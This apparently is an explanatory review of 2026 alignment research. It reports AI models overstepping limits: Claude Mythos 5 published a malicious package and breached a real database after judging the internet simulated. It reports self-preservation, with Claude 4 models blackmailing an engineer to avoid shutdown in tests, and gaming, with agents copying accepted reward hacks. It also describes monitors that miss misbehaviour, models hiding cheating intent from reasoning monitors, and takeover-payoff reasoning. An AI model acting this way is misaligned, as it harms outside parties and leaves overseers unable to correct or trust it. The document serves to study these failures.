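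In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The instructions did not specify which systems it was allowed to touch.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, for its target to install. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

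Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. In July, Anthropic took this largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. For the September assessment, Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the run. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its steps.

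At one point the model wrote that PyPI's defences looked like the real internet. In the next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, then that it was fairly confident this was a simulation. The limit seems to have registered, and the reasoning that followed seems to have overridden it. Anthropic also paused copies of the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to the upload, almost 90% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By the time it published the package, almost none did.

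Another experiment looks more like overruling. Anthropic rewound the run to the moment before that commitment and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, about the same as without the added signs. When the model saw a line of output explicitly identifying the machine as a live host on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

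Reminders worked only briefly. When the model had just read an instruction to leave alone every system not named in the task, it stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time if it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40% after three turns. Anthropic suspects that the model continues partly because it has already been continuing. Rob Hall's turnaround time seems to have lost its influence on him in a similar way as he kept climbing.

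In the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the limit was apparently never triggered. The model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered it because it shared a name with the fictional target, and almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so it did have a limit that depended on authorisation.

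An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Stopping may have been luck, because the model continued in most replays.

These were unusual conditions. People had given the models false information, and the models ran without the safeguards that come with the released versions. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of tests, and found no further cases as severe. (UK government testers reported a separate incident, which the September assessment did not cover.)

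Silencing can also mislead observers. One of Anthropic's new monitors reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so it is hard to say how they would behave on a real network.

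### A teammate's accepted cheat

Those models had worked alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined what happens when AI agents can see one another's work. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models.

The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They were told not to write code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Of the agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone.

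Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. The models' parameters and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Agents may have treated the label "accepted" as permission. They often gave it as their reason for copying, which would make this a case of overruling. In one experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, while 4 of 68 cheated when given an empty record and no such sentence. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

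Permission can't fully explain the cheating, though. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. The honest solutions in the record all failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat also showed agents how to pass.

Vaid compares this with research on social norms, which finds that people follow a rule less when they see others break it and meet with approval. Similarly, more of Milgram's participants refused to go on when others refused first. Warnings from honest agents could also reduce cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and only 2 after two warnings. However, once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

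Vaid's agents passed on much less than human cultures do. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Among fresh agents that took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The increase in cheating might last longer if developers trained a new model on the accepted work.

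Not every model copied the cheats it saw. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so neither company's models are reliably more resistant. All the tasks involved programming, and the forbidden act was minor compared with breaking into a company.

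### Training on cases and training on reasons

Reasoning can also support a limit. In fictional dilemmas that Anthropic used as tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to train this out. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across three kinds of dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

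The researchers began with about 10,000 examples of an AI facing a very similar temptation and not giving in. They then regenerated the responses with instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in the new examples still did the right thing, but was more likely to explain why.

In a third dataset, the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma rather than having to resist anything itself. The user might, for example, be deciding whether to get round some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal.

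| Training data | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar temptations, resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, resisted with reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of near-identical cases, and used about a twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced the best overall result on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. A habit triggered by familiar temptations could hardly explain these results, because the advice contained no such temptations for the AI. They are some of the better evidence that training can install something closer to goal content.

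The result depended heavily on how carefully the advice was written. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

The models' explanations changed as well. Before training, a model that chose blackmail might call it an ethical grey area and point to the high stakes. In one example after the advice training, the model considered blackmail, rejected it as manipulative and accepted its own shutdown. But a model could have learned to write and act like a principled assistant without having the motives it describes.

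Training a model only on cases can make it look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of these tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that training an AI to be easily satisfied would produce only a superficial fix.

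Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. On realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. Training on the documents about bad behaviour did make behaviour worse in settings similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic used different models, documents and tests, and perhaps Anthropic's documents worked better because they explained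 the reasons for good conduct.

Anthropic's own view has also become more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments from May, which showed that some training generalises much better than other training, but it suggests that such successes are hard to repeat across everything a model does. Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company, even though Anthropic had been using the newer methods since Opus 4.5.

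OpenAI has also moved towards principles. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the company's public description of intended model behaviour around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Models are meant to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining under human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

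The Mythos 5 incident exposed a weakness in relying on a model's judgement. A principle against harming outsiders offers no protection once the model has concluded that the outsiders are simulated. A fixed rule to touch only the systems named in the task would have covered that case whatever the model believed, but somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand. Developers probably need both fixed rules and the model's judgement.

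### Paying an AI to cooperate

A limit doesn't need to be as strong if the model gains little by breaking it. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation Redwood Research, proposes giving AIs some of what they want, much as societies try to ensure that nobody has to steal to eat. Suppose an AI wants a high score from whatever grades its work. Developers could promise to calculate a training update with the maximum reward after every task and never put the updated model into use, which would cost them little.

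Developers would set the payment by offering the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and a gamble with a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome, such as no payment. They would adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI had no preference between the two, and repeat this for many kinds of task. Then they would pay that amount whenever they had not caught the AI undermining their control.

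In symbols, let the outcome it wants most be worth 1 and the neutral outcome 0. The guaranteed payment is then worth $u$, which is 0.99 here. If the AI believes with probability $c$ that the developers will keep their promise, and thinks an attempt to seize control would succeed with probability $p$, it does better by cooperating as long as

$$p < u\,c$$

An AI that is 95% sure of being paid would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 94%. If it is only 50% sure, the threshold falls to just under 50%. Developers would therefore have to keep their promises even in experiments, so that the AI would have reason to trust them.

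According to the essay, securing an AI's reward might also improve its work. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but is less useful out of the trainer's sight or near a spilled bag of treats. Similarly, an AI that badly wants a high score may do sloppy safety research if it knows that people can't check the results. If its reward were already secure, its other motives, such as a wish to help, might have more influence.

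The inequality assumes that developers could easily provide everything the AI wants from taking control. According to the essay, however, an AI might hide a larger ambition. If 90% of its unwanted motivation were easy to satisfy and 10% were a desire for power, satisfying the easy part could leave the desire for power to drive its behavior. An AI might also overestimate its chances of taking control or distrust the offer. Such offers are also unlikely to restrain a vastly superhuman AI unless it is already mostly aligned.

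A satisfied AI might also stop trying. Developers could train it to work hard again, but it might then no longer be content with a reward that is easy to provide. The satisfaction would also presumably last only as long as the rewards continued, just as appetite drugs work only while people take them.

There is almost no evidence yet on whether this would work. The essay describes twice offering Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model reluctantly chose the donation once and declined to choose the other time. It generally denied having preferences of its own, which could be true or just what it thought people wanted to hear.

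A guaranteed reward might have stopped Mythos 5 if its only goal was to finish its task, as it apparently was, but might not have if the cause was momentum or a bias towards seeing situations as simulations. According to the essay, some cheating is likely to be fixed habit, and some is likely to come from trained-in delusions about what developers intended, neither of which a reward would remove.

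### Why stronger systems remain untested

Models already outperform their makers at some tasks, but in all these experiments people could still recognise the failure. Vaid knew which test was faulty, and Anthropic could confirm that PyPI was real, rewind the run and change what the model saw. A system far more capable than its trainers might act in ways they could not evaluate. It might also behave well in tests because it recognised that it was being tested.

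*Returning to ARC* notes that even optimists about monitoring and control typically expect these methods to fail eventually, once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. The methods may fail at about the same time, plausibly before AI is broadly superhuman, so using several may offer less protection than it seems to.

Good results from today's models may also be weak evidence of how models would behave in a much larger role. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to training a network to recognise ordinary forks, then showing it a wooden one with two tines, lit strangely and seen from below. Most safety tests change the situation much less than that. The essay counts the step from training a chatbot to having it run the world among the larger changes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*,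 an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

The evidence may also become harder to collect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Vaid describes an experiment in which researchers penalised models when a monitor found an intention to cheat in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down that they meant to. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.
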